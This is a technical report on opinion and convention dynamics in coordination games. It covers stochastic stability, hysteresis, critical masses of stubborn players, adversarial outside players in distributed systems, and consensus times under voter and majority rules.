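If all players share a bias h above zero, consensus on +1 has the highest potential, because every link joins players in the same state and every player has the favoured state. However small h is, the population spends nearly all its time in this consensus once mistakes are rare enough. Consensus on −1 is still an equilibrium if nobody is stubborn, but its potential is lower by 2nh. For 100 players with a bias of 0.01, the difference is 2, so the population spends about seven times as long in consensus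 on +1 as in consensus on −1 if β is 1, and about 22,000 times as long if β is 5.

With biases that differ between players, consensus on +1 is the only stochastically stable pattern exactly when every non-empty group T satisfies

(sum of the biases in T) + (weight of the links between T and the rest) > 0.

Rare mistakes select consensus on +1 if, starting from that consensus, moving any group of players to −1 would lower the potential. In the earlier example of five linked players, one had a bias of 3 towards −1 and the others each had a bias of 1 towards +1. The condition holds for every group, so rare mistakes select consensus on +1, even though consensus on −1 has the larger margin of robustness.

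A split can also last when players make mistakes. The earlier groups A and B have five players each and a single link between them. If all players have the same bias, a split is never stochastically stable. But if everyone in A has a bias of 0.3 towards +1 and everyone in B has a bias of 0.3 towards −1, the split has a potential of 22 and each consensus has only 21. Opposing biases above 0.2 are enough to make the split stochastically stable, although a player needs a bias above 4 to be stubborn.

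### The selected state may not be the best one

Mistakes do not necessarily lead a population to the state that is best for it. In an example from Young, people choose between two kinds of computer. The easier kind gives each user 8, plus 1 for each neighbour who also has it, and the other kind gives 4 for each neighbour who also has it. If everyone has four neighbours, each person gets 12 when all use the easier kind and 16 when all use the other. The population still spends nearly all its time using the easier kind.

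This happens because players consider only their own gain from switching. A player with two neighbours using each kind gets 10 from the easier computer and 8 from the other, so chooses the easier one, ignoring how the other's better network would benefit the neighbours. The threshold for the easier kind is therefore below one half. When all players are alike, mistakes lead in the long run to the state with the lower threshold, which game theorists call risk-dominant.

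In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), Kandori, Mailath and Rob showed how ongoing mistakes, which they call mutations, narrow down the possible long-run equilibria. In models of this type, players make mistakes with the same small probability regardless of how much a mistake lowers their payoff, so one can compare equilibria by counting the mistakes needed to leave them. Suppose 100 players are all linked to each other, revise simultaneously and have a threshold of 0.4 for +1. Leaving consensus on −1 takes 40 simultaneous mistakes, and leaving consensus on +1 takes 61. As mistakes become rarer, leaving +1 becomes far less likely than leaving −1, so the population spends nearly all its time in consensus on +1.

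The conclusion that the favoured convention wins in the long run depends on what causes the mistakes. If players in −1 make mistakes with probability ε² and players in +1 with probability ε, the 40 mistakes are about as unlikely as 80 of the other kind. Since 80 is more than 61, rare mistakes then select −1. This could happen if people experiment less under the old convention than under the new one.

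### Outside players fixed on the worse convention

Engineers use log-linear learning to coordinate sensors, wind turbines and vehicles because it makes the group settle on the better convention without central control. Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017), in *Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems*, ask whether an adversary could exploit it. As in the model of Ye and colleagues, a player receives 1 + α for matching a neighbour on +1 and 1 for matching on −1. The adversary attaches outside players, who always play −1, to chosen members of the network, and each of these members then receives an extra 1 for choosing −1.

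Consensus on +1 stays the only stochastically stable pattern exactly when every non-empty group T of members satisfies

α > (a − c)/m

where a is the number of members of T with an outside player attached, c is the number of links between T and the other members, and m is the number of links with at least one end in T. If T moves from +1 to −1, the potential loses 1 + α for each of the m links. It gains 1 for each of the m − c links inside T and 1 for each of the a attached players. The condition ensures that the loss exceeds the gain.

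Suppose every member has d ordinary neighbours and the adversary attaches one outside player to each member. For the whole population of n members, a is n, c is zero and m is nd/2, so the condition becomes α > 2/d. Smaller groups never require a larger α, since a group of t members touches at least td/2 links. On a ring, where d is 2, α must exceed 1. In a fully connected group of n, it must exceed only 2/(n − 1), which is 0.2 for 11 members and 0.02 for 101. The threshold is lower in a large fully connected group because each member has many ordinary neighbours to outweigh its one outside player.

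Without mistakes, these outside players could not move anyone away from consensus on +1. A ring member in that consensus receives 2 + 2α from its two neighbours and would get only 1, from the outside player, if it switched. The adversary succeeds by changing which consensus is more likely in the long run when players make mistakes.

Sparse networks are vulnerable to a smaller number of outside players too. Brown and colleagues prove that k of them, spaced as evenly as possible, can make −1 the selected consensus on a ring of n players whenever α is below k/n. On any network, they can do this only if α is no higher than k divided by the number of links. *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games*, by Paarporn, Canty and colleagues (2019), considers rings in which everyone is linked to the nearest m players on each side. An adversary who does not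 know the network cannot do damage once α reaches 1/m, so the plain ring, where m is 1, is the most vulnerable.

Collins and Brown (2020), in *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games*, add a personal penalty p for choosing −1. Bringing a connected network of n members and m links to −1 then takes mα + np outside players, rounded up. With α = 0.5 and p = 0.1, an 11-player ring needs 7 and a fully connected group of 11 needs 29. The formula assumes that the adversary can attach several outside players to one member and that all members end up in the same state.

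### Why a larger advantage is not always safer

An operator who can program the players might make them act as if the advantage of +1 were larger than it is. Paarporn, Alizadeh and Marden (2019), in *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games*, show that this protects against one kind of influence and makes another more harmful. Let α₀ be the true advantage and α the advantage the players act on.

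In a broad attack, the adversary attaches one outside player to every member and chooses whether each outside player supports +1 or −1. If α exceeds 3/2, this attack causes no loss on any connected network with at least three members. The hardest of these networks to protect is a line of three members, which has three outside players but only two links between members.

In a focused attack, the adversary instead forces some members to keep one state. The rest do best by responding to the true payoffs, and they can choose wrongly if α is inflated. Suppose α₀ is 0.25 and a member has five neighbours held at −1 and two held at +1. Choosing −1 would earn 5. If α is slightly above 1.5, the member values the two matches on +1 at just over 5 and chooses +1, which actually earns 2.5. In general, when α is above α₀, the worst possible loss is a fraction 1 − (1 + α₀)/(1 + α) of the best total payoff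 achievable given the forced members.

| Advantage the players act on (true value 0.25) | Worst loss from a broad attack | Worst loss from a focused attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 37.5% |
| Just above 1.5 | 0% | about 50% |
| 0.25 or just above 1.5, chosen by a coin toss | 30% | about 25% |

The coin toss in the last row helps because no single attack is the worst for both values of α. The losses in that row are averages over the toss. With a single value, the operator would need an α above 6/7 to keep the loss from a broad attack to 30%, and the worst loss from a focused attack would then be about 33%.

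### Outside players who move, and one-way influence

If the outside players keep changing whom they influence, the game no longer has a potential function. Brown and colleagues then use Young's 1993 method, which compares the most likely routes between equilibria. When β is large, the probability of a mistake is roughly e^(−β × the payoff it loses), so the most likely route is the one with the smallest total loss.

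Suppose one outside player moves to a random member of a ring at every step, and α is below 1. The population can leave consensus on −1 when a member without the outside player switches by mistake, for a payoff loss of 2. It can leave consensus on +1 when the member with the outside player switches by mistake, for a payoff loss of 2(1 + α) − 1 = 1 + 2α. After either switch, the new state can spread round the ring without further mistakes. When α is below 1/2, leaving +1 requires the smaller loss, so consensus on −1 prevails in the long run if mistakes are rare.

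The table shows how small the advantage must be for an adversary to bring this about on a ring of ten players. A "fully informed" adversary knows everyone's current state and chooses new targets at each step.

| Outside players | Fixed positions | Random positions | Fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

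When the outside players' positions are random, nine of them have no more effect on the selected consensus than one. Each member sometimes has an outside player and sometimes does not, and when mistakes are rare enough, there is time for either situation to occur. More outside players may still bring about consensus on −1 sooner.

Networks with one-way influence also lack a potential, and Young sets them aside as needing separate treatment. The long-run shares of time still exist because every move has positive probability, but adding up the biases can predict the wrong consensus. Suppose two leaders influence each other and each has a bias of 0.1 towards +1. A hundred followers respond to both leaders, and each has a bias of 0.5 towards −1. All links have weight 1, and nobody is stubborn. If the leaders ignore the followers and mistakes are rare, the leaders are in +1 nearly all the time.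 The followers then join them, since two neighbours in +1 outweigh a bias of 0.5. If the same links are mutual, the potential applies and the followers' biases dominate the sum, so everyone is in −1 nearly all the time when mistakes are rare. On one-way networks, a bias matters more the further its holder's influence reaches, and no general formula replaces the potential.

### How long the long run is

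Stochastic stability describes how a population behaves after unlimited time. When mistakes are rarer, the prediction is sharper, but the population takes longer to reach the predicted state. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, therefore asked how quickly populations reach the selected consensus. He found that history largely determines behaviour in a large population where anyone may meet anyone, but that mistakes may determine it where people interact with only a few neighbours.

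The difference can be large. Suppose 100 players revise simultaneously, have a threshold of 0.4 for +1, start in −1 and each make a mistake with probability 5% in each period. If they are all linked to each other, 40 must make a mistake in the same period for the rest to switch to +1, which happens less than once in 10²⁵ periods. If they form a ring, two adjacent mistakes are enough to start a run of +1 that can spread, and such mistakes happen in about one period in five.

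In the fully connected group, consensus on −1 is metastable. It lasts a very long time before a rare run of chance events ends it, so over any realistic period the better prediction is that the population stays where it started. In simulations on a ring of ten players, Brown and colleagues also found that stochastic stability predicted short-term behaviour poorly. At β = 2, a single randomly moving outside player needed almost a hundred times longer to bring the population to −1 when α was 0.6 than when it was 0.4.

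Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, measure the obstacle for any network with mutual links. Imagine that the players switch from −1 to +1 in some order. At each point, count the links between those who have switched and those who have not, and subtract the total bias of those who have switched. The highest value along the way is the height of the barrier for that order. If Γ is the height for the best order, the waiting time under log-linear learning is roughly e^(2βΓ) when mistakes are rare. (The full theorem also checks whether some part of the network has a higher barrier after everyone else has switched.)

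With 100 players and a bias of 0.5, Γ is 1.5 on a ring, where only the first switch requires a mistake. In a fully connected group, Γ is 2,475, reached when half the players have switched. Part of the gap arises because players with 99 links lose more by a mistake. If each link and bias in the fully connected group had only 1/99 of its weight, Γ would still be 25 and would keep growing with the population.

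On a square grid, the barrier is forming a block of +1 large enough to grow. Young gives an example in which matching a neighbour on +1 is worth 3 and matching on −1 is worth 2. Each player in a two-by-two block of +1 has two neighbours in each state, and so prefers to stay at +1. A player in the block would lose 2 by switching to −1, after which the others may follow, while an outsider next to the block would lose 3 by switching to +1. The block is therefore more likely to shrink than to grow. In a three-by-three block, two players must switch to −1 by mistake before a whole side can disappear, for a total loss of 4. Growth still requires a loss of only 3, so this block is more likely to expand.

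Young turns this idea into a general test. A group is r-close-knit if, for every subgroup, the number of links from the subgroup to members of the group is at least r times the sum of the subgroup members' neighbour counts. A link within the subgroup counts once as a link but twice in the sum, once for each end. This test is stricter than Morris's cohesion, which applies to each member separately. The two-by-two block is 1/2-cohesive but only 1/4-close-knit, because it has four internal links and its members' neighbour counts add up to sixteen.

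If a group is more close-knit than the threshold for +1, it spends nearly all its time in +1 when mistakes are rare, even if everyone else stays in −1. For a threshold of 0.4, a six-by-six square on a grid or six consecutive players on a ring are enough. When everyone belongs to such a group of limited size, the groups can switch separately and at the same time. The waiting time until nearly everyone is in +1 then has an upper limit that does not depend on population size or the starting pattern. Young proves this for players with no individual tastes, where the advantage of +1 comes only from matching.

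The speed depends on how the network is connected as well as on how many neighbours each player has. Montanari and Saberi prove that on a grid where everyone has four neighbours, any positive common bias keeps the barrier below a limit that does not depend on population size. On a random network where everyone also has four neighbours, the barrier grows in proportion to the population if biases stay below 2, so the waiting time grows exponentially. Adding random long-distance links to a grid can have the same effect when biases are small. Such links help a disease spread, since one contact is enough to pass it on, but a player needs enough neighbours in +1 at once, and random links scatter the early adopters' influence among players who see mostly −1.

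The slow spread does not depend on the potential or on log-linear learning. Montanari and Saberi also prove that waiting times grow exponentially with population size for a broad class of mistake rules, including one where all players revise at once and err with a fixed probability. The proof requires that every fairly small group has very many neighbours outside it and that the biases are small enough.

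## Shares of biased and stubborn players in well-mixed populations

In a well-mixed population, any player may meet any other, so all players face the same mixture of states and no group can keep its state by interacting only among its members. The outcome depends on how many players favour each state, how strongly they favour it, and, most of all, the update rule by which players choose a state based on what they see. Depending on this rule, the share of stubborn players needed to bring everyone else to their state ranges from almost zero to one half.

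### A crowd of 100

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might start a riot. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

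A riot can be modelled as a complete network in which each player has a total weight of 99. The biases fall in steps of 2, from 100 for the player most willing to riot to −98 for the least willing, and only the most willing player is stubborn towards +1. Lowering the second most willing player's bias from 98 to 96 stops the riot.

In the altered crowd, a riot of all 100 people is still an equilibrium. If anyone else joins by mistake, there are enough rioters for the two people with a threshold of 2, and the cascade can resume. This may help explain Macy and Evtushenko's (2020) finding that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to small differences between crowds, and so more predictable.

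Let F(s) be the share of people whose threshold is at most s. If a share s is rioting now, a share F(s) will riot in the next period. If no one is rioting at first, the share of rioters therefore settles at the lowest s for which F(s) = s.

Granovetter applied his threshold model to 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot follow a normal distribution with an average of 25. About six people riot when the standard deviation is just below 12.2, but nearly everyone does when it is just above. The average threshold is the same, but the wider spread gives enough people low thresholds to keep the cascade going.

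Chance can have the same effect. If crowds of 100 are random samples from a city where thresholds are evenly spread from 0 to 99%, about 37% of crowds have nobody with a threshold of 0. Another 14% have exactly one person with a threshold of 0 but nobody with a threshold of 1. About half of all crowds therefore end with at most one rioter, and two cities with identical populations can have very different histories of riots.

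### Hysteresis under a common bias

In *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, Michard and Bouchaud use the random-field Ising model to study an outside influence that slowly pushes everyone towards +1 and then slowly eases off, like a subsidy that rises and later falls. Physicists use the model for magnets, whose magnetisation follows one path as an outside field grows and another as it shrinks (Sethna, Dahmen and Perković, *Random-Field Ising Models of Hysteresis*).

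Each player's bias has a personal part, which never changes, and a common part F, which does. Let J be a player's total weight and m the average state of the population, between −1 and 1. A player chooses +1 if

(personal bias) + F + Jm > 0.

If all personal biases are zero, a population in state −1 stays there until F exceeds J, and then everyone switches. When F falls again, nobody switches back until it drops below −J. Between these two values of F, the population may be in either state, depending on its history, an effect called hysteresis.

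Personal differences make the range smaller. If the personal biases follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the average state of a large population satisfies

m = 2Φ((F + Jm)/σ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Solving this equation gives the points at which the population jumps:

| Standard deviation of personal biases | Share in +1 just before the upward jump | Common bias at the upward jump | Common bias at the downward jump |
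|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | J | −J |
| 0.2J | 5% | 0.57J | −0.57J |
| 0.4J | 12% | 0.29J | −0.29J |
| 0.6J | 23% | 0.10J | −0.10J |
| 0.8J or more | no jump | no jump | no jump |

With a standard deviation of 0.4J and no common bias, more than 99% of a population that starts in −1 stays there. About nine in ten are still in −1 when the common bias rises to 0.28J, but at 0.29J nearly everyone moves to +1. More than 99% then stay in +1 even if the common bias returns to zero. If the common bias rises only to 0.28J before returning to zero, the population ends up almost as it was before the increase.

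The same equation describes Granovetter's crowd with normally distributed thresholds. An average threshold of 25% corresponds to a common bias of 0.5J, and a standard deviation of 12.2 percentage points in the thresholds corresponds to 0.244J in the biases. With that standard deviation, the equation gives an upward jump at a common bias of 0.50J.

The jump disappears when σ reaches √(2/π)J, or about 0.8J. *Hysteresis and Avalanches in the Random Field Ising Model* gives this value for the well-mixed model. If the average state rises by a small amount δ, every player's sum rises by Jδ, and the players who switch in response raise the average by at most √(2/π)(J/σ)δ. When σ is above the critical value, this increase is less than δ, so each round of switching is smaller than the one before, and the population changes smoothly and follows the same path in both directions. On networks where players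 have only a few neighbours, the two paths can differ even without a jump.

Michard and Bouchaud compared the model with data on falling birth rates in Europe, the spread of mobile phones and the end of applause at concerts. If people decided independently, a change that took half as long would be twice as fast at its peak, so peak speed would vary with duration to the power of −1. With imitation near the critical point, the model predicts an exponent of −2/3 instead. The measured exponents were between about −0.6 and −0.7, and some applause stopped abruptly, as the model predicts for strong imitation. These results support a role for imitation, but they don't test hysteresis, because that would require the outside pressure to rise and then fall.

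If players sometimes make mistakes, the less favoured state is only metastable, so hysteresis is temporary. If mistakes are very frequent, there is no hysteresis. For identical players, the equations in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (Bouchaud, 2012) imply that no convention can last if players revising their choice in a unanimous population go against it more than about 12% of the time.

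### Players who sample a few others

People often see only a few others' choices before making their own. Mukhopadhyay, Mazumdar and Roy (2020) analyse two rules for this case in *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents*. Their states 0 and 1 correspond to −1 and +1 here, and +1 is the favoured state. They model bias as a reluctance to reconsider the favoured state, so players in +1 revise at only ρ times the rate of players in −1, with ρ below 1.

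Under the voter rule, a revising player copies one randomly chosen player. A change in either direction requires a meeting between two players in different states, so the next change is towards +1 with probability 1/(1 + ρ), whatever the current shares. If k of N players start in +1, the probability that everyone ends in +1 is

(1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρᴺ).

Suppose ρ is 0.99 and 10% of players start in +1. In a population of 100, +1 wins with a probability of 15%, compared with 10% without bias. In a population of 10,000, the probability is above 99.99%. Even with a very small bias of this kind, the favoured state is almost certain to win if it starts with a fixed share of a large enough population.

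The bias also speeds up agreement. Starting from an even split, 10,000 unbiased players each revise about 6,900 times on average before they agree. If ρ is 0.6, the population agrees after about 23 time units, where a player in −1 revises once per time unit on average.

Under the majority rule, a revising player samples two others and adopts the majority state among the three of them, so it switches only if both are in the other state. If a share x of the population is in +1, upward moves occur at a rate proportional to (1 − x)x² and downward moves at a rate proportional to ρx(1 − x)². Upward moves are more frequent when x > ρ(1 − x), or

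x > ρ/(1 + ρ).

For ρ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.375. In a large population, +1 almost certainly reaches consensus if it starts above this share, for example at 40%, and almost certainly loses if it starts below, for example at 35%. For +1 to win from a starting share just above 10%, its players would have to revise only one-ninth as often as the others.

The rules differ because small groups have much less influence under the majority rule. If 1% of players are in the favoured state, +1, a player who samples one person finds that person in +1 once in 100 revisions on average, while a player who samples two finds both in +1 once in 10,000.

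A bias towards +1 can remove the starting threshold if it works even when nobody else is in +1. *Undecided State Dynamics with Stubborn Agents* (Berenbrink, Biermeier and Hahn, 2024) describes a variant in which a revising player adopts +1 with probability α and otherwise samples two others as before. The population quickly agrees on +1 from any start if α is above 1/9, but agreement takes a time that grows exponentially with the population if α is below 1/9 and few players start in +1.

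### Stubborn players on both sides

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also add stubborn players to the majority rule, this time with no other bias. Let a be the share of the whole population that is stubborn in +1, b the share that is stubborn in −1, and x the share of the remaining, flexible players who are in +1. In a large population,

dx/dt = (1 − x)[(1 − a − b)x + a]² − x[(1 − a − b)(1 − x) + b]².

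The first square is the probability that a flexible player in −1 samples two players in +1, and the second is the probability that a flexible player in +1 samples two in −1.

When 20% of the population is stubborn on each side, the equation has two stable equilibria, with either 12.7% or 87.3% of the flexible players in +1, and an unstable equilibrium at 50%. In a simulated population of 100, the share stayed near one of the stable values for a long time, jumped to the other after an unusual run of samples, and later jumped back. Both equilibria are thus metastable, and the population can switch between them even when the biases stay the same and players make no mistakes.

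Such jumps become rare as the population grows. The transition rates imply that, among 100 players, an even split of the flexible players is about one-fourteenth as common as either of the usual divisions. Among 1,000 players with the same shares, it is about a billionth as common, so the population almost never crosses from one side to the other.

The equation also determines how many stubborn players are needed to merge the two metastable states. Let p be the share of the whole population in +1, including stubborn players. If both sides have the same stubborn share a, the flexible players in −1 are a share 1 − p − a of the population and those in +1 are a share p − a. Upward and downward moves balance when

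(1 − p − a)p² = (p − a)(1 − p)²,

which we can rearrange to

(2p − 1)(p(1 − p) − a) = 0.

One solution is always p = 1/2. The others satisfy p(1 − p) = a, which requires a to be at most 1/4 because p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4. The two metastable states therefore merge when each side has 25% stubborn players. With more than that, the population stays near an even split wherever it starts. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes a similar change in related models, where the distribution of opinions has two peaks with few stubborn players and one with many.

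### The critical mass when nobody opposes it

If all stubborn players are in +1, b is zero and everyone in −1 is flexible. The balance is now

(1 − p)p² = (p − a)(1 − p)².

Consensus on +1, where p = 1, is always a solution. Dividing by 1 − p gives the other possible equilibria:

2p² − (1 + a)p + a = 0.

This has real solutions only if (1 + a)² − 8a = a² − 6a + 1 ≥ 0. For shares between 0 and 1, that means a is at most 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2%. Above this critical mass, the only equilibrium is consensus on +1, so all the flexible players adopt +1.

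Both this threshold and the 25% above are calculated from the equation of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues. Galam and Jacobs (2007), in *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics*, derived the same values from a slightly different process. Their process repeatedly divides the population into random groups of three, and all flexible members of a group adopt its majority state. The two processes differ in the speed of change but have the same equilibria.

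Below the critical mass, stubborn players convert very few others by themselves. If 10% of the population is stubborn and everyone else starts in −1, fewer than 2% of the flexible players end up in +1. The stubborn players can still win if at least about 44% of the whole population starts in +1.

Just above the critical mass, stubborn players win slowly. Galam and Jacobs calculated a case in which 20% of players were stubborn supporters of +1 and everyone else started in −1. +1 gained a majority after 15 rounds, and practically everyone had adopted it after only six more.

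The share of stubborn players that +1 needs to win depends on how many players are stubborn in −1. If 15% of the population is stubborn in −1, Galam and Jacobs find that +1 needs about 20.5%, a lead of about 5.5 percentage points, to win a majority from any start. It then settles at about 82% of the population, since the stubborn −1 players never switch. With a lead of two points, 17% against 15%, +1 wins a majority only if it starts with more than about 47% of the population.

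A bias among the flexible players reduces the critical mass. If flexible players in +1 revise at ρ times the rate of the others, the downward moves in the balance are multiplied by ρ. For ρ = 0.6 and no stubborn opponents, the same calculation gives a critical mass of 11.7%. A group of 12% can therefore win with this bias if its members are stubborn, even though the bias alone is too weak to help it.

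### Why other rules give other figures

The figure of 17.2% applies to players who switch after finding two others in the opposite state. Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking co-existence*, study a family of rules in which the influence of a group is its share of the population raised to a power q. If q is a whole number, a flexible player samples q others and switches only if all of them are in the opposite state. The balance with one-sided stubborn players becomes

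(1 − p)p^q = (p − a)(1 − p)^q.

The critical mass is the largest a for which this has a solution with p below 1:

| What makes a flexible player switch | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| One sampled player in the other state (voter rule) | any share above zero |
| Influence with q = 1.31 | about 7% |
| Two sampled players, both in the other state | 17.2% |
| Three sampled players, all in the other state | 25% |
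| Four sampled players, all in the other state | about 30% |
| A majority of the whole population in the other state | 50% |

As q grows, the critical mass approaches one half, the value the threshold rule also requires on a complete network without a bias. A small group has more trouble getting players to switch when they demand more evidence first, even if those players have no preference between the states. Experimenters who measure a critical mass among people may not find any of these values, because participants follow their own rules for switching.

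Kitching and colleagues cite studies of language change that suggest a q of about 1.31. Other studies found values below 1, such as 0.24 and 0.46, for the influence of a group on an individual. With q = 0.5, a dissenting minority of 1% has as much influence as one would expect from 10%. Near consensus, such a minority gains members faster than it loses them, so a large population never reaches full agreement, however many stubborn players support one side.

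### Stubborn players under the voter rule

Under the voter rule, stubborn players on both sides have a gradual effect. The balance is (1 − p − b)p = (p − a)(1 − p), which simplifies to

p = a/(a + b).

On average, the population divides in the same proportion as its stubborn players, however few there are. If 20.5% of the population stubbornly supports one side and 15% the other, the first side averages about 58% of the population, compared with 82% under the majority rule. There is no tipping point, and adding a few stubborn players to one side shifts the average only slightly unless there were few stubborn players to begin with.

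*On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) shows that the fluctuations around this average depend on the number of stubborn players, not their share. With one stubborn player on each side, the population keeps drifting, and every possible division is about equally likely in the long run. With 50 on each side, the share in +1 has a standard deviation of about five percentage points around one half, even among a million players, so 100 stubborn players can prevent the rest from forming a lasting large majority.

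If all the stubborn players are on one side, any positive share wins, but only because the flexible players have no preferences. Kitching and colleagues also consider a population in which half of the flexible players prefer each state. After meeting someone in the other state, a player switches with probability (1 + ε)/2 if it prefers that state and (1 − ε)/2 if it does not. The critical mass is then

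2ε²/(1 + ε²).

When players are three times as likely to move towards their preferred state as away from it, ε is 0.5 and the critical mass is 40%. When the two probabilities are 55% and 45%, the critical mass is 2%. Opposing preferences can therefore protect a mixed population from a stubborn minority even when everyone copies single individuals, but weak preferences offer little protection.

### Players who become undecided first

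In the model of Berenbrink and colleagues, a player who meets someone in the other state becomes undecided, then adopts the state of the next decided player it meets. Players in state +1 ignore a meeting with a player in the other state with probability s. Berenbrink and colleagues call this stubbornness, but this report treats it as a bias because the players can still change state.

If the initial shares in +1 and −1 are x₊ and x₋, the outcome tips at

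s = 1 − x₊/x₋.

For example, if 30% of players start in +1, 60% in −1 and the rest undecided, the tipping point is 1/2. In a large population, +1 almost certainly wins if s is clearly above this value, and −1 if s is clearly below it. Very close to the tipping point, either can win. The theorem applies when +1 starts with a fixed share of the population, no larger than that of −1, and at most half of the players are undecided.

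If nobody starts undecided and s is 0.4, +1 needs an initial share of 37.5%, the same threshold as under the majority rule with ρ = 0.6. In both models, a player has to meet the other state twice before changing sides, and players in +1 give way 0.6 times as readily as players in −1.

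## How strong a persistent bias must be on a large network, and how long it takes

A constant bias that makes nobody stubborn can leave a whole population on the old convention forever. This changes if the bias acts at random and never stops, as when an advertiser wins over a few people each day whatever their friends do. Suppose everyone starts with the old convention, −1, and each player who revises has some chance of adopting the new one, +1, even if all its neighbours are in −1. Suppose also that no player leaves +1 once everyone has adopted it. From any state, there is a small chance that the players still in −1 all revise next, one after another, and all adopt +1. Such a run eventually occurs with probability one, so everyone ends up in +1 however weak the bias is.

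The push must favour only one side for consensus to last. If it sometimes favours −1 as well, players keep leaving any consensus, and *Effect of higher-order interactions on noisy majority-rule dynamics with random group sizes* (2026) notes that a strict consensus time is then not well defined. With a one-sided push, consensus is certain. Some populations reach it after a few dozen revisions per player, but others first settle into a mixture of +1 and −1 that outlasts any realistic period of observation.

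### Players who sometimes adopt the new convention outright

*Biased Opinion Dynamics* (Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and colleagues, 2020) adds a push of this kind to the majority rule and the voter rule. At each step, one random player revises. It adopts +1 with probability α, and otherwise it follows its neighbours. Under the majority rule, players break ties at random. The paper labels the states 0 and 1, and its α is a probability, not the payoff advantage of earlier sections. This is equivalent to giving the revising player a bias larger than its total weight with probability α, and no bias otherwise.

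Under the majority rule, agreement can take extremely long on dense networks. Suppose α is at most (1 − ε)/2 for some ε between 0 and 1, and each of the n players has at least Δ neighbours. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected number of single-player updates before everyone is in +1 is at least

e^(ε²Δ/6)/(6n).

For 1,000 players with at least 600 neighbours each and α = 0.25, so that ε = 0.5, the bound is e²⁵/6,000, or about 12 million updates. Each player therefore revises at least 12,000 times on average before the new convention wins, even though at least a quarter of all revisions lead to +1.

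The population spends this time in a metastable mixture. As long as no player sees half of their neighbours in +1, each player who revises adopts +1 with probability 0.25 and −1 otherwise, so about a quarter of the population is in +1. The majority rule starts to favour the new convention only when some player sees at least 300 of their 600 neighbours in +1, and the usual number is about 150. When the number rises towards 300 by chance, the next change is more likely to lower it than raise it, so it nearly always falls back.

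The actual wait is much longer than the bound. If each of 600 neighbours is in +1 with probability 0.25, the probability of at least 300 being in +1 is below 1 in 10³⁷. Even with 1,000 players who could each be the first to have that many neighbours in +1, the expected wait exceeds 10³³ updates. With 1,000 players and the same α, the bound exceeds a single update only if everyone has at least 209 neighbours, so it is uninformative on sparser networks.

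If α is above one half and every player has at least a large enough multiple of log n neighbours, the network reaches full consensus on +1 in order n log n updates. This is because once everyone has revised, each player is in +1 with probability at least α, so nearly everyone has a majority of neighbours in +1.

### Why the voter rule and rings are fast

The voter rule has no such slow phase on any network. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues prove that for any α above zero, the population agrees on +1 within (2/α) n ln n updates with probability at least 1 − 1/n. For 1,000 players and α = 0.25, this is about 55,000 updates, or 55 per player, with probability at least 99.9%. With α = 0.001, about 14 million updates are enough.

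Tracing a player's state back to its origin shows why. At its latest revision, the player either adopted +1 outright or copied a neighbour, whose state came from an earlier revision, and so on. The player is still in −1 only if this chain of copying reaches the start without an outright adoption. Each revision in the chain is an outright adoption with probability α, so long chains are rare no matter which neighbours the players copy. After t updates, the probability that a given player is in −1 is at most (1 − α/n)ᵗ, which falls to 1/n² at the time given in the theorem.

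The same bound holds for the majority rule on a ring when ties are broken at random, because the rule is then identical to the voter rule, in which a player copies a random neighbour. Under both rules, a player adopts its two neighbours' state if they agree, and adopts +1 with probability one half if they differ. If tied players keep their state instead, the population still agrees quickly, because two adjacent players in +1 never leave that state.

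Mossel (2026), in *Consensus times for monotone aggregation dynamics*, proves that without bias, in a well-mixed population of N players, the voter rule (copying one player) can take on the order of N² updates to reach consensus, while following the majority of three sampled players takes at most on the order of N log N. Small minorities disappear quickly under the majority rule, which speeds up agreement when neither state has an advantage but delays a new convention that has to start as a small minority.

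Less is known about the majority rule on other sparse networks. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected time grows no faster than a power of n on trees where nobody has more than about log n neighbours. Their preliminary experiments suggest that agreement is not always fast when players have few neighbours. It was fast for values of α such as 0.1 and above, but the time rose sharply when α became small enough, at around 0.01 on the Petersen graph, which has ten players with three neighbours each. It also remains open whether a push of at least one half guarantees agreement in about n log n updates on every network.

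### Players who need to see the new convention twice

A lasting influence can also change what players see of one another instead of what they choose. Capannoli, Cruciani and colleagues (2025), in *A Phase Transition for Opinion Dynamics with Competing Biases*, study this on networks where each player follows a list of others, as on a social media platform. A player revising its state looks at two randomly chosen people from its list, possibly the same person twice. Each look shows +1 with probability p whatever that person's state, and otherwise shows the true state. The player adopts +1 if both looks show +1 and −1 otherwise, whatever its own previous state.

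The distortion favours the new convention, but the need for two sightings works against it. The paper calls the old state red and the new one blue. It uses "stubbornness" for the number of sightings needed, although these players can always change. Everyone starts in −1, and each player revises once per time unit on average.

Tracing a player's state backwards works here too, but the trail can now branch. At the player's latest revision, there are three possibilities:

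- With probability p², the distortion affects both looks. The player is in +1 regardless of anyone else, and the trail ends.
- With probability 2p(1 − p), it affects one look. The player's state then depends on one other person, and the trail moves to that person.
- With probability (1 − p)², it affects neither. The trail splits in two, unless both looks happened to fall on the same person.

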